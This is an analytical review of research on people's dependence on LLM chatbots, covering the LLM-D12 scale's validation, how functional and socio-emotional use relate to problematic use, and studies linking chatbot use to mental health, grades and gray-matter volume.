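The LLM-D12 deals with this by scoring instrumental dependency and relationship dependency separately. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.) Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, started with 26 questions covering how personally relevant the chatbot feels, parasocial bonding, productivity, and relying on it for decisions. They tested the wording on 27 people, then recruited British adults online in spring 2025. After removing incomplete and careless responses and six people without a usable gender group, they had 526 users, most under 40.

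They first checked whether people with higher overall scores were more likely to agree with each question. Seven questions failed this check, all worded in reverse so that agreeing meant being *less* dependent. The only reversed question left was about using the chatbot "solely as a tool".

The researchers then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of related questions without specifying the groups in advance, on a random half of the sample (263 people). Neither two nor three factors fitted the remaining 19 questions well. The researchers removed three questions with weak links to the factors and four that overlapped too much with others, leaving 12. They judged that two factors fitted these 12 better than three. Adding a third factor should reduce χ², a measure of misfit, but the published value is 92.1 with three factors and 73.1 with two, so at least one of these figures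 is probably a misprint.

Next came a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure chosen in advance, on the other 263 people. Besides the CFI, researchers often report the root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (*N* − 1)))

where *N* is the number of people. It spreads the excess misfit over the degrees of freedom and the sample, and researchers usually accept values up to about 0.08. The two-factor model had a χ² of 133.98 with 53 degrees of freedom, which gives an RMSEA of 0.076. Its CFI was 0.958. With all 12 questions on a single factor, χ² rose to 507.74, and the excess misfit was 5.6 times as large. Chen, Xue, Li and Luo's scales of instrumental and emotional support showed a similar increase, about fivefold.

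The second half of the sample may not have been a fully independent test. The methods section describes a first exploratory analysis of the *full* dataset to remove poor questions. If the researchers did this, answers from the second half influenced which questions were kept, which would make the fit look better than it was.

Later studies are more convincing on this point because they surveyed new people. Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model*, confirmed the two factors among 402 German-speaking users and found that the questions worked alike for men and women, so researchers can compare their average scores. The fit was weaker among the 386 people in Spain whom Tran and colleagues surveyed (CFI 0.91, RMSEA 0.10), though two factors still fit much better than one. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues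 (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, got a good fit with 387 people after dropping the "solely as a tool" question. All three teams included people who had worked on the original scale, but it is hard to see how that could produce the same two factors in three languages.

#### How closely the two kinds of dependence go together

Yankouskaya and colleagues report that the two factors share 50% of their variation, which implies a correlation of 0.71. A second estimate in the paper, based on the correlations between individual questions, is 0.59. Both figures estimate the correlation without measurement noise. Given the scales' reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.91, the actual scores should correlate at about 0.5 to 0.6, similar to the 0.54 that Chen and colleagues report for instrumental and emotional support. People who depend on a chatbot in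 one way therefore tend to depend on it in the other.

A tendency to agree with questions regardless of their content may explain some of this, since agreeing raises a person's score on 11 of the 12 questions. Reversed questions would have offset that tendency, but nearly all of them were dropped at the first step.

The loss of the reversed questions also weakens Yankouskaya and colleagues' argument that dependence on chatbots is a new phenomenon. They argue this because some of the discarded questions resemble symptoms of internet addiction, such as spending longer than intended. But the question about time was reversed ("I spend exactly the time and have the conversations I need, without exceeding"), so it may have failed because people stumble over reversed questions, not because control over time is unrelated to dependence.

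#### What the 12 questions measure

The LLM-D12 measures dependence, so its instrumental score doesn't show how many tasks someone uses a chatbot for. Four of the six instrumental questions are about decisions, such as feeling less confident when deciding without the chatbot. Only one of the original six questions on productivity remains. A programmer who could no longer write code without help, but who made her own decisions, might get a middling score. A woman who couldn't decide without a chatbot whether to leave her partner would score high on instrumental dependency, although most people would call her problem emotional.

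Unlike two of the instrumental questions, none of the relationship questions is about how people feel without the chatbot. They are about whether people share details of their private lives with it, treat it as "a genuine companion" and feel less alone thanks to it. The man who talks about football with a chatbot every evening could agree with all of these and not mind if it disappeared. To that extent, the relationship score measures a kind of use or a bond as much as dependence. Researchers would learn very little from a correlation between this score and socio-emotional use, because sharing one's private life with a chatbot is itself socio-emotional use.

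Neither half of the LLM-D12 includes a question directly about harm. The closest item is about whether the chatbot reduces the need to talk to other people, which one person may consider a loss and another a relief. The LLM-D12 therefore can't be used as a measure of problematic use.

Instrumental dependency was more common than relationship dependency. On the scale from 1 to 6, British users averaged about 3.5 on the instrumental questions and 2.4 on the relationship questions. In Spain the averages were about 2.7 and 2.2, so the typical person disagreed with both sets.

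#### Dependence, frequency of use and other traits

In the British sample of the LLM-D12 studies, frequency of use had a partial correlation of 0.30 with instrumental dependency and 0.13 with relationship dependency, holding constant the device, the place of use and whether people typed or spoke. These correlations are calculated here from the regression test statistics. Frequency therefore accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation in instrumental dependency and 2% in relationship dependency. These figures probably understate the links, because nearly everyone in the sample was a frequent user (an average of 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 10).

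The Spanish sample was more varied. People who used a chatbot several times a day averaged 18.0 on instrumental dependency, on a scale from 6 to 36, compared with 13.5 for those who used one less than daily. Scores varied so much within each group that, assuming they were roughly normally distributed, a random person from the less frequent group would be more dependent than a random person from the other about three times in ten. Part of this overlap arises because Tran and colleagues accepted people who didn't use a chatbot almost daily only if they felt significantly dependent on one. Still, the sample shows that some people feel dependent on a chatbot without using it almost daily.

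Researchers validate a new scale externally by checking whether it correlates with established ones as theory predicts. In every version with available results, both instrumental and relationship dependency correlated positively with trust in the chatbot and with internet addiction. Among British users, instrumental dependency had the stronger correlation with both. In Spain, none of the correlations differed reliably between the two kinds of dependency. A preference for effortful thinking had no clear correlation with either kind in Britain or Spain, but in Germany people with high relationship dependency reported less of it.

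These results support the LLM-D12 as a measure of dependence, but they give only modest support for separating instrumental from relationship dependency. If the two scores reflect different conditions, they should differ in some of their correlates, and in Britain they did. Frequency of use, trust and internet addiction were more closely associated with instrumental dependency, while using a phone and speaking aloud were more closely associated with relationship dependency.

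### Whether people divide by kind or by degree

Latent profile analysis, unlike factor analysis, groups people with similar scores. In *Uncovering the Nexus Between Attitudes Toward LLMs and Problematic Dependency on Them*, Rahman, Ali and Yankouskaya (2026) applied it to the 526 British users' scores for instrumental dependency, relationship dependency, acceptance of AI and fear of AI.

The analysis produced two groups, labelled "dependence-oriented" and "independence-oriented" users. The dependence-oriented users scored higher on relationship dependency, were more accepting of AI and found chatbots more helpful in personal matters. They were also more depressed and anxious. The independence-oriented users were pragmatic and hardly relied on chatbots for relationships.

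The abstract does not list instrumental dependency among the differences, but the two groups very probably differ on it too. If they were two standard deviations apart on relationship dependency, and the two scores correlate at 0.5, their expected difference on instrumental dependency would be about one standard deviation. In that case, the groups would differ in how much they depend on a chatbot rather than in what they depend on it for.

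If instrumental dependency turned out to be equal in both groups, everyone would depend on chatbots for tasks and decisions to about the same degree, and some people would also depend on them for company. These would still not be two opposite types, which would require one group with high instrumental and low relationship dependency and another with the reverse. Even then, "independence-oriented" would hardly describe the first group, because its members would rely heavily on chatbots for tasks.

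#### How two factors can produce groups that differ in degree

There can be two kinds of dependence even if people divide into more and less dependent groups. School marks are similar. Marks in algebra correlate more closely with marks in geometry than with marks in French, so mathematics and languages form two factors. But most pupils who are good at one subject are fairly good at the other, so sorting a class into two groups by their marks would probably separate stronger pupils from weaker ones.

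The same can be shown with a little algebra. Take two scores, *x* and *y*, each with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and let them correlate at *r*. A person's overall level is (*x* + *y*) / √2, and the balance between the two is (*x* − *y*) / √2. Then

variance of level = 1 + *r*

variance of balance = 1 − *r*

With a correlation of 0.5, the variances are 1.5 and 0.5. Overall dependence then varies three times as much as which kind of dependence is stronger, so an analysis that looks for two groups will tend to separate high scorers from low scorers. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the two *uses* among students, which gives variances of 1.05 and 0.95. With that correlation, the analysis would be about as likely to separate people by which use is stronger as by how much they use chatbots overall.

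Latent profile analysis can also divide a continuous range of scores into groups where no natural boundary exists, much as one could divide adults into tall and short. The groups depend on which variables are included. Rahman and colleagues included acceptance of AI, which correlates with both kinds of dependence, and this made a split between generally high and generally low scorers more likely.

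Schokkenbroek (2026) measured both forms of dependence, along with people's motives, well-being and choice of platform, and found five groups instead of two: functional users, pragmatic users with low dependence, users with moderate dependence seeking enjoyment, social users with high dependence, and users with very high dependence and many motives. These groups differ in kind as well as in degree, which gives more support to the idea of distinct patterns. Even so, the most dependent people had several motives rather than one.

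### Whether addiction criteria fit

Many of the questionnaires are based on the assumption that problematic chatbot use resembles an addiction, but neither the American Psychiatric Association's manual nor the World Health Organization's classification includes a diagnosis for it. The APA manual recognizes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more study, while the WHO classification includes both gambling and gaming disorders.

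Critics object that criteria taken from gaming treat ordinary reliance as an illness. Nothing is wrong if the programmer thinks about her next prompt on the train, gets irritable during an outage, hands over more of her work each month and cheers up when the chatbot finds a bug, but a questionnaire could count these as preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance and mood modification. Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that clinical criteria could pathologize behavior that is useful or depends on the situation. Dagnino and colleagues make a similar point about what they call "adaptive delegation", which they compare to relying on calculators and search engines.

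They also argue that the criteria are incomplete. Unlike a slot machine, a chatbot can simulate understanding of its user's feelings and agree with whatever the user believes. Someone might gradually come to prefer it to other people without needing to use it more and more or feeling ill without it, so questions about tolerance and withdrawal would not detect this preference.

The reply is that some people do lose control of their use, which addiction criteria were written to detect. In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* (2025), Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali argued that some patterns of use match known features of addiction, including tolerance and conflict with daily life. Several of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed found signs of tolerance, withdrawal and compulsive use. Dagnino and colleagues accept this evidence and object only to making addiction the sole or main framework.

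Vasiliu describes a case that shows why identifying problematic use requires criteria other than hours. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression used ChatGPT to play out romances with five virtual lovers, all modeled on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day on this, far less than a programmer might spend with a chatbot at work, but his sleep and his job suffered, and he was under considerable stress. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and to rule out romantic themes. He improved over the next ten days, though one case can't show that the change of theme helped.

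Withdrawal alone is weaker evidence of problematic use. When the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported grief, anger and distress, which Vasiliu compares to withdrawal. Their distress shows that they were attached to something, but not that the attachment had been damaging their lives. People also grieve when they lose a friend or a pet, and this isn't taken as a sign of addiction.

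Dagnino and colleagues propose separating problematic from harmless use by impairment, loss of control or distress. This answers most of the objection, provided that researchers examine the answers about harm separately, because a person can get a high total from harmless signs alone. Suppose a questionnaire has 11 questions, each scored from 1 to 4, and three of them concern harm. A person who strongly agreed with the other eight and strongly disagreed with those three would score 35 out of 44. Someone who answered 3 to every question, including those about harm, would score only 33.

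Estimates of how common dependence is also vary, which Vasiliu attributes partly to differences between questionnaires. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, and a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe in which 33% showed addictive patterns. Because there is no agreed threshold for harm, these figures don't measure the share of young people harmed by chatbots.

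Asking people about harm can miss some of it, because they may not notice it. Dagnino and colleagues cite experimental evidence that students who had worked with AI did worse at problem-solving and coding when they lost access to it. Anyone who loses a useful tool can be expected to do somewhat worse, so the students may not have become less skilled. To find out, researchers would have to compare them with similar students who had practiced without AI. If there were a lasting loss of skill, the programmer might sincerely but wrongly say that her chatbot had done her no harm.

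## Which use goes with problematic use

In the study that compares the two uses most directly, socio-emotional use is much more closely linked to problematic use than functional use is. Much of the other research is weaker evidence because it measures how lonely, anxious or attached people are, but not what they use the chatbot for.

### What Hu, Mao and Kim measured

In *How social anxiety leads to problematic use of conversational AI*, which Wang and colleagues cite, Hu, Mao and Kim surveyed users in China with an average age of 27. They proposed that socially anxious people are lonelier, that lonely people ruminate more (go over the same worries repeatedly), and that people who ruminate are more prone to problematic use.

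The answers fitted this chain from social anxiety to problematic use. Even if the chain is real, it may explain little, because the coefficients of its steps are multiplied together. If each of the three steps had a coefficient of 0.4, the chain would account for a link of only about 0.06 between social anxiety and problematic use.

Social anxiety was more strongly associated with problematic use, and rumination less strongly, among people who felt that the AI had a mind. The social anxiety result would be expected if they treated the AI as company, but the rumination result is harder to explain that way.

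Since the survey didn't ask what people used the AI for, some of the problematic use may have been functional. Hedrih lists Siri and Amazon Echo, alongside ChatGPT, as examples of conversational AI. A lonely person could ask Siri for football scores many times a day without confiding in it.

The missing step is that lonely or anxious people use AI for company. There is some evidence for it: *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* cites studies in which loneliness and attachment anxiety (worry about whether close relationships will last) predicted an interest in chatbots as companions. But even if loneliness goes with both socio-emotional use and problematic use, the two uses need not go with each other. If *x* and *y* each have a known correlation with *z*, the correlation between *x* and *y* can lie anywhere in the range

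r(xz) × r(yz) ± √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

If loneliness correlates at 0.3 with both, the range runs from −0.82 to 1, which rules out almost nothing.

The same chain also leads to dependence on AI in general. Li, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 758 students for *How self-efficacy influences Chinese university students' GenAI dependency*. Students with less confidence in their abilities were more socially anxious, anxious students ruminated more, and students who ruminated more were more dependent on generative AI. After accounting for anxiety and rumination, however, more confident students were more dependent, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They suggest two reasons, neither of which has much to do with company or comfort: academic pressure, and students mistaking the AI's abilities for their own.

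Hu, Mao and Kim's study supports the claim that socially anxious, lonely people who ruminate tend to report more problematic use. It can't show that socio-emotional use is more closely linked to problematic use than functional use is.

### Attachment and emotional bonds

Later researchers came closer to socio-emotional use by asking people how attached they were to the AI. Heng and Zhang, in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 500 Chinese adults. (They give the number as 504, but their counts of men and women add up to 509.) They used Hu, Mao and Kim's scale of problematic use and found these correlations with it:

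| Measure | Correlation with problematic use |
|---|---|
| Attachment anxiety | 0.475 |
| Tendency to see AI as human | 0.681 |
| Emotional bond with the AI | 0.799 |

The correlation of 0.799 between the bond with the AI and problematic use is unusually high for this field. Correcting for measurement error in both scales raises it to about 0.86, so the two share nearly three-quarters of their variation. Holding the bond constant lowers the correlation between attachment anxiety and problematic use from 0.475 to about 0.14. Anxiously attached people may therefore have trouble controlling their use mainly because they become attached to the AI. But the bond and problematic use questionnaires may measure much the same thing, or some people may agree with most statements about AI.

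Heng and Zhang didn't ask about functional use, and people can also form a bond with a chatbot that they use only for tasks.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 666 people from online communities for users of AI companions. Two-thirds used the AI mainly for role-play, virtual romance, psychological support or confiding. Only 24 people used it mainly for study, work or finding information, too few for a useful comparison.

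Loneliness correlated only weakly with dependence in this group (0.194). The link disappeared (a coefficient of 0.016) once the researchers accounted for how human the companion seemed and how well it met users' psychological needs. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hu, Mao and Kim, because loneliness may help explain who starts using an AI companion but not which users then find it hard to stop.

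Liu and colleagues also found, in a result their title refers to, that the link between having one's needs met by the companion and depending on it was stronger among lonely users (0.41) than among less lonely ones (0.23). But the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they looked only at users of the five named companion apps, the group in which one would most expect to find it.

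#### Attachment and the two kinds of dependence

In *Attached to the Algorithm*, Zapf, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2026) gave 515 university students and staff the LLM-D12 and a questionnaire about their close relationships, to see whether instrumental and relationship dependency go with different kinds of insecurity.

Instrumental dependency was highest among people high in attachment avoidance, who dislike opening up to others or relying on them, and attachment anxiety added only a little to it. Relationship dependency was highest among people high in both avoidance and anxiety. It was also higher among younger adults, while instrumental dependency did not vary with age.

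These results suggest that the two kinds of dependence have partly different correlates, but they don't fit the idea that functional users have no personal troubles. A student's dependence may be instrumental and still stem from how she gets on with people, for example if she takes every coursework question to a chatbot because she hates asking her tutor for help.

### Both uses in the same people

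*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. The researchers surveyed 114 American adults in August 2025 who had taken part in a five-week experiment a year earlier. Two questions measured emotional use and six measured functional use, such as using AI to learn or to finish tasks faster. They also asked how often people used 13 AI products and took each person's highest answer as their frequency of use.

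The published correlations are enough to calculate what each use adds when the other is held constant:

| Predictor | Correlation with problematic use | Coefficient with both uses in the model | Coefficient with frequency added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional use | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Functional use | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Frequency of use | 0.44 | not included | 0.16 |

Functional users reported more problematic use, but almost entirely because many of them also used AI emotionally (the two uses correlated at 0.48). The difference between 0.69 and 0.37 is too large to be chance, even with only 114 people. Suh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more complicated model. This is the best evidence for the second half of the claim, because it compares both uses in the same people and accounts for how often they use AI.

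The study has a serious limit, though, because hardly anyone in it had a problem. The average score for problematic use was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. The results mostly reflect differences between people who disagreed strongly with the statements and people who disagreed less strongly, so the findings may not hold for people who can't stop using chatbots.

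One of the two questions on emotional use was also about using AI "to overcome certain difficulties". A programmer who uses AI to fix bugs could agree with that. If many people took "difficulties" to include practical problems like this, the emotional score includes some functional use.

Although the study lasted a year, the researchers asked about the two uses and problematic use at the same time. A year earlier, they had asked *why* people used AI. Wanting company correlated at 0.51 with problematic use a year later, and instrumental motives, such as wanting information, correlated at 0.31. When Suh and colleagues put these two motives into one model with escape and entertainment, they could not reliably tell the four apart. A link with instrumental motives was also harder to detect because 38% of people gave the highest possible answer to every question about them. So the evidence that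 the kind of use matters is weaker for problematic use a year later.

The follow-up also provides a small test of Hu, Mao and Kim's chain, in which loneliness comes before problematic use. Loneliness at the start of the study correlated at only 0.03 with problematic use 14 months later, while loneliness at the end correlated with it at 0.29. The sample is so small that the first correlation is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.2, but it doesn't support the order Hu, Mao and Kim propose.

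#### A larger study of motives

Chen, Miao and Yang (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, asked 1,258 Chinese university students about the same four motives. Their outcome was dependence, measured with five questions such as whether students feel anxious when they can't use AI. The regression also included personality, depression, social anxiety and background:

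| Motive | Standardized coefficient | Extra points of dependence per point of motive |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Social | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Instrumental | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Entertainment | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With the other motives held constant, students who used AI for company were hardly more dependent than those who used it for information. Per point on the questionnaire, the information (instrumental) motive had the larger coefficient, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Its standardized coefficient is the smaller of the two because instrumental answers varied less, and less variation in a predictor makes its standardized coefficient smaller.

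Escape was the strongest predictor. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* gives an example item from the same scale, about using AI to get away from family, friends or other problems. This is emotion regulation, so it counts as socio-emotional use under the usual definitions. But a student could escape from a quarrel at home by coding with a chatbot until morning, and his conversations would look purely functional.

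The social coefficient may understate the role of wanting company. The escape and social motives were the most strongly correlated pair of measures in Chen and colleagues' data, and a regression has trouble separating the contributions of correlated predictors. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that wanting company is especially risky and wanting information is not.

#### Adding job insecurity

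No published study seems to have measured both uses, problematic use and job insecurity in the same people. The nearest substitute is to put Suh and colleagues' results beside those of the Beijing employees:

| Kind of use | Correlation with job insecurity, Beijing | Correlation with problematic use, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Socio-emotional | −0.10 | 0.69 |

The differences are in opposite directions, as the claim requires. But functional use is much more closely linked to problematic use than to job insecurity, so it would be odd to call job insecurity the characteristic problem of functional users. The two samples also differ in country, occupation and questionnaire, so the table can't replace a single survey.

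### Outcomes that include socio-emotional use

Many scales of problematic use count using a chatbot to feel better as a symptom. People who use one for comfort will then score higher even if they have no trouble stopping. Some pairs of questions are nearly the same:

| Study | Question about the outcome | Question about a predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Turning to AI "to alleviate feelings of helplessness or anxiety" | Using AI "to manage my feelings" |
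| Liu and colleagues | Having "a special emotional attachment" to the companion | Feeling "a genuine sense of connection" with it |
| Liu and colleagues | Feeling that it "really understands me as a person" | Feeling that it understands subtle meanings |

Hu, Mao and Kim's scale has the same problem, because changing one's mood is one of its six components (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*). Heng and Zhang also used this scale, so the overlap may have contributed to their correlation of 0.799.

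How much this matters depends on how many of the scale's questions overlap with socio-emotional use. Suppose a scale has six questions that correlate at 0.4 with each other. If socio-emotional use correlates at 0.5 with one question about mood and at zero with the other five, it will correlate at about 0.12 with the total. If it correlates at 0.5 with three questions about comfort or attachment and at zero with the other three, its correlation with the total will be about 0.35. In both cases, socio-emotional users have no more trouble controlling their use than other users do.

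By this calculation, the overlap can't fully account for Suh and colleagues' result. Only one of their ten questions on problematic use is about relieving bad feelings. Even if it correlated perfectly with emotional use, the other nine would correlate with emotional use at about 0.60, assuming that all ten questions vary equally, which is clearly higher than the correlation for functional use. Suh and colleagues repeated their analysis of motives without the question about becoming absorbed in AI, but they kept the one about feelings.

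Liu and colleagues' study is much more vulnerable to this problem, because three of its six questions are about the relationship with the companion. The other three are about failed attempts to cut down, distress without the companion and difficulty controlling use. A factor analysis could not separate the two sets of questions, which had an estimated correlation of 0.9998. People probably answered all six according to their general feeling about the companion. Otherwise, the correlation would mean that everyone who is attached to an AI companion also struggles to control their use, which is hard to believe.

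Researchers who want to know whether comfort-seeking leads to loss of control need to measure loss of control without asking about comfort. One defense of including questions about comfort is that relief from bad feelings helps make a habit hard to break, so it belongs in any measure of addiction. That may be true, but researchers can't test the idea with a scale that already assumes it.

#### Why the scales may miss functional problems

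The choice of questions can also hide problems with functional use. Before they wrote their scale, Chen, Wang and colleagues interviewed 31 students who felt highly dependent on conversational AI. The students described leaving their thinking to the AI as well as using it to improve their mood. The researchers drafted 51 questions, including four on this "cognitive outsourcing". The final 20-question version has a group of questions about mood but no group about outsourcing.

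Two students with equally little control over their use could therefore get different scores. One who talks to a chatbot to cheer herself up would gain points for it, while one who can no longer plan an essay alone might gain none. Similarly, Suh and colleagues asked about lost sleep, hiding one's use and putting off necessary tasks, but not about being unable to do those tasks without AI.

### Compulsive and harmful use for study and work

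Some people seem unable to stop using chatbots when they study or work. Dagnino and colleagues describe research that defines compulsive use as a persistent need to use AI to complete tasks or solve problems. In another study they reviewed, dependent participants doubted their own skills when they weren't allowed to use AI. Overreliance on AI tended to go with academic stress and high expectations of what AI can do.

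Dagnino and colleagues cite evidence that students with AI tools solved more problems correctly but understood the concepts less well. Students who get good marks can miss this harm, at least until the exam.

Anxiety can also drive functional use. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* reports a link between chatbot dependence and anxiety, and suggests that students under pressure use chatbots for immediate reassurance. For example, a student might use a chatbot for coursework but have it check the same essay nine times the night before a deadline, mainly to calm down. The survey was cross-sectional, so the link may exist simply because anxious students use chatbots more.

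Such cases may help explain a surprising result from Suh and colleagues. People with stronger instrumental motives reported more problematic use a year later, and emotional use accounted for nearly all of this link. Suh and colleagues suggest that people may drift from using AI for tasks to using it for emotional reasons, but they asked about the two uses only once, so they can't tell whether anyone drifted. The student with the essay would fit the same pattern without any change in how she uses AI, because she could truthfully say that she uses it both to improve her work and to manage her feelings.

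There is also some direct evidence against a special link between socio-emotional use and problematic use. In the British sample of the LLM-D12, instrumental dependency correlated more strongly with internet addiction than relationship dependency did. If the link held for dependence as well as use, one would expect the reverse.

However, many people who depend on AI deny the usual signs of addiction. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who were dependent on AI with others who were not. The typical dependent participant gave the lowest possible answer when asked about difficulty controlling use, lost sleep and damaged relationships. None of these answers had a statistically significant correlation with dependence, but the correlation for difficulty controlling use was 0.34, so a larger sample or a less strict test might well have found a link.

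Even if socio-emotional use is riskier for each person, functional users could still make up a large share of people with problematic use because functional use is more common. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* cites a survey in which 42% of adult chatbot users sought information, 10% emotional support and 4% companionship. Suppose that these groups don't overlap, and that problematic use affects 3% of people seeking information and 8% of those seeking support or companionship. Among 1,000 chatbot users, about 13 information seekers and 11 people seeking support or companionship would then have problematic use.

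## Mental health, grades and brain structure in users of each kind

People who turn to chatbots for company might be worse off in ways other than losing control of their use. Wang and colleagues, whose paper states the claim about two patterns, looked at mental health, grades and the brain. They recruited 248 young adults in Chengdu, in southwestern China, then excluded two with poor scans, eight with poor questionnaire data and 16 who had not used a chatbot in the past month. The remaining 222 included 119 women and had an average age of 21. None reported a past or present mental disorder, so the results are about differences among fairly healthy students.

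Each student had an MRI scan and then answered questions about their chatbot use and their mental health over the past month. They also looked up their grade-point average in the university's records. These are the partial correlations, with sex and age held constant:

| Outcome | Functional use | Socio-emotional use |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 0.182 | −0.065 (not significant) |
| Depression | Not significant | 0.186 |
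| Social anxiety | 0.142 | 0.148 |
| General mental health | Not significant | −0.154 |

Students who used chatbots more for their work had better grades, and students who used them more for company or comfort were more depressed and socially anxious and had worse general mental health. Wang and colleagues also asked about loneliness but report no significant link between it and either use.

All of these links are weak. With a correlation of 0.186, socio-emotional use accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in depression. A student one standard deviation higher on socio-emotional use would score about 0.4 points higher on a nine-point depression scale. If both scores followed a normal curve, 56% of the students in the upper half for socio-emotional use would also be in the upper half for depression, compared with 44% of those in the lower half. The link between functional use and grades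 is just as weak. A student one standard deviation higher on functional use would have a grade average about 0.07 points higher, in a group that averaged 3.50 out of 4.

The depression score came from a single question about how much students had been bothered by feeling sad, down or uninterested in life. Noise in the answers may make the link look weaker than it is. If the question had a reliability of 0.6, for example, the correlation without that noise would be 0.24. The same answer could also come from a student whose grandmother died last week or from one who has felt hopeless for a year. The social anxiety score is more dependable, because it came from ten questions with a reliability of 0.93.

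Three measures of chatbot use (general, functional and socio-emotional) and five outcomes make 15 correlations, and the more correlations researchers test, the more likely a few are to look significant by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Wang and colleagues report that the link between general use and grades survived this correction with a *p*-value of 0.013, so they can't have divided by more than three. Dividing by 15 would give a threshold of 0.0033, which none of their correlations would pass. That would be too strict, since depression and social anxiety tend to go together and aren't really separate tests. Still, results like these need to be replicated in other samples, as the one for depression has been.

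### Comparing two correlations from the same students

The table seems to show two different profiles, with good grades on one side and poor mental health on the other. But only a direct test can establish that two correlations differ. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, describes several such tests. One of the older ones, by Williams, is

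*t* = (r(1) − r(2)) × √((*n* − 3)(1 + r(12)) / (2*R* + *m*² × (1 − r(12))³ × (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1)))

where

*R* = 1 − r(1)² − r(2)² − r(12)² + 2 × r(1) × r(2) × r(12)

Here r(1) and r(2) are the correlations of the two uses with the outcome, *m* is their average, r(12) is the correlation between the two uses and *n* is the number of people. In a sample of this size, a *t* above 2 or below −2 is unlikely to arise by chance. The formula includes r(12) because both correlations come from the same people. If students who scored high on one use nearly always scored high on the other, even a small gap between r(1) and r(2) would be unlikely to arise by chance.

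Functional use seems to be more closely linked to good grades than socio-emotional use is. Among 222 students, grades had a correlation of 0.182 with functional use and −0.065 with socio-emotional use, and the two kinds of use had a correlation of 0.050 with each other. Comparing the first two correlations gives a *t* of 2.7, and chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. These are partial correlations, which makes almost no difference to the result.

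Students who used chatbots heavily for their work were about as socially anxious as those who used them heavily for comfort (*t* = 0.07). In their abstract, Wang and colleagues mention social anxiety only in connection with socio-emotional use, so someone who read only the abstract would think functional users were not socially anxious.

The comparison for depression matters most, but it can't be made from the published figures because Wang and colleagues don't report the correlation between functional use and depression. They say only that it wasn't significant, which in a sample of this size means it was between −0.13 and 0.13. The gap between the two uses would be clear only if that correlation were about zero or negative. If it were 0.10, *t* would be only 0.9. The same uncertainty applies to general mental health. So among these students, the two uses demonstrably differ only in their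 links with grades.

García‐Pérez simulated ten such tests and found that half were unreliable even with well-behaved data, and that none was reliable with every kind of skewed data he tried. This calls for some caution here, because most students gave answers near the bottom of the scale for socio-emotional use. Another of the tests, by Steiger, gives nearly the same result for grades (2.67). Diedenhofen and Musch's free program, *cocor*, runs these tests on published correlations, so researchers don't need the original data.

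### What the brain scans found

Wang and colleagues used software to estimate, from three-dimensional MRI scans, how much gray matter, the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies, there was around each point in the brain. At each point they tested whether students who used chatbots more had more or less gray matter, holding constant sex, age and the size of the space inside the skull. Testing so many points would produce many false results, so they counted only clusters of neighboring points so large that chance would rarely produce one anywhere in the brain.

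Students who scored higher on socio-emotional use had less gray matter in a cluster on the left side of the brain. The cluster covered part of the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge above the ear that helps people understand speech and other people, and part of the amygdala, a structure deep inside the brain important for fear and emotional arousal. Students who used chatbots for any purpose on more days of the week had more gray matter in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead and helps with planning and self-control, and in a visual area at the back of the brain.

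Functional use had no significant link with the volume of any brain region. Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that both general and functional use are linked to larger prefrontal volume, but they found that link only for general use. The two measures are related, but not closely enough to assume that a result for one applies to the other.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second analysis. They divided each brain into 90 regions and calculated how similar the gray matter was in every pair, which gave them a network of similar regions for each student. Among other things, they measured how much the regions that resembled a given region also resembled one another. This figure was higher for the right hippocampus, a structure important for memory, in students who used chatbots on more days (0.277), and lower for a small visual region in students with more socio-emotional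 use (−0.232). They again found no association with functional use. The networks show similarity between regions, not physical connections, so a higher figure for the hippocampus doesn't mean that signals travel through it faster or that the student remembers more.

#### How strong the brain findings are

The test statistic at the center of the temporal cluster was 4.35, which converts to a partial correlation of about 0.28 between socio-emotional use and gray matter. That is higher than any of the correlations with mental health, but it is an overestimate. The researchers searched the whole brain and reported the point with the strongest link, and a point is more likely to rank first if chance has inflated its correlation.

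Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis after adding back the 16 people who hadn't used a chatbot recently, and report largely the same findings. This checks whether excluding those people affected the results, but it isn't a replication, because 222 of the 238 people were in both analyses. Even with this overlap, the temporal cluster shrank by about a third, and the visual area linked to general use no longer appears in their table of results.

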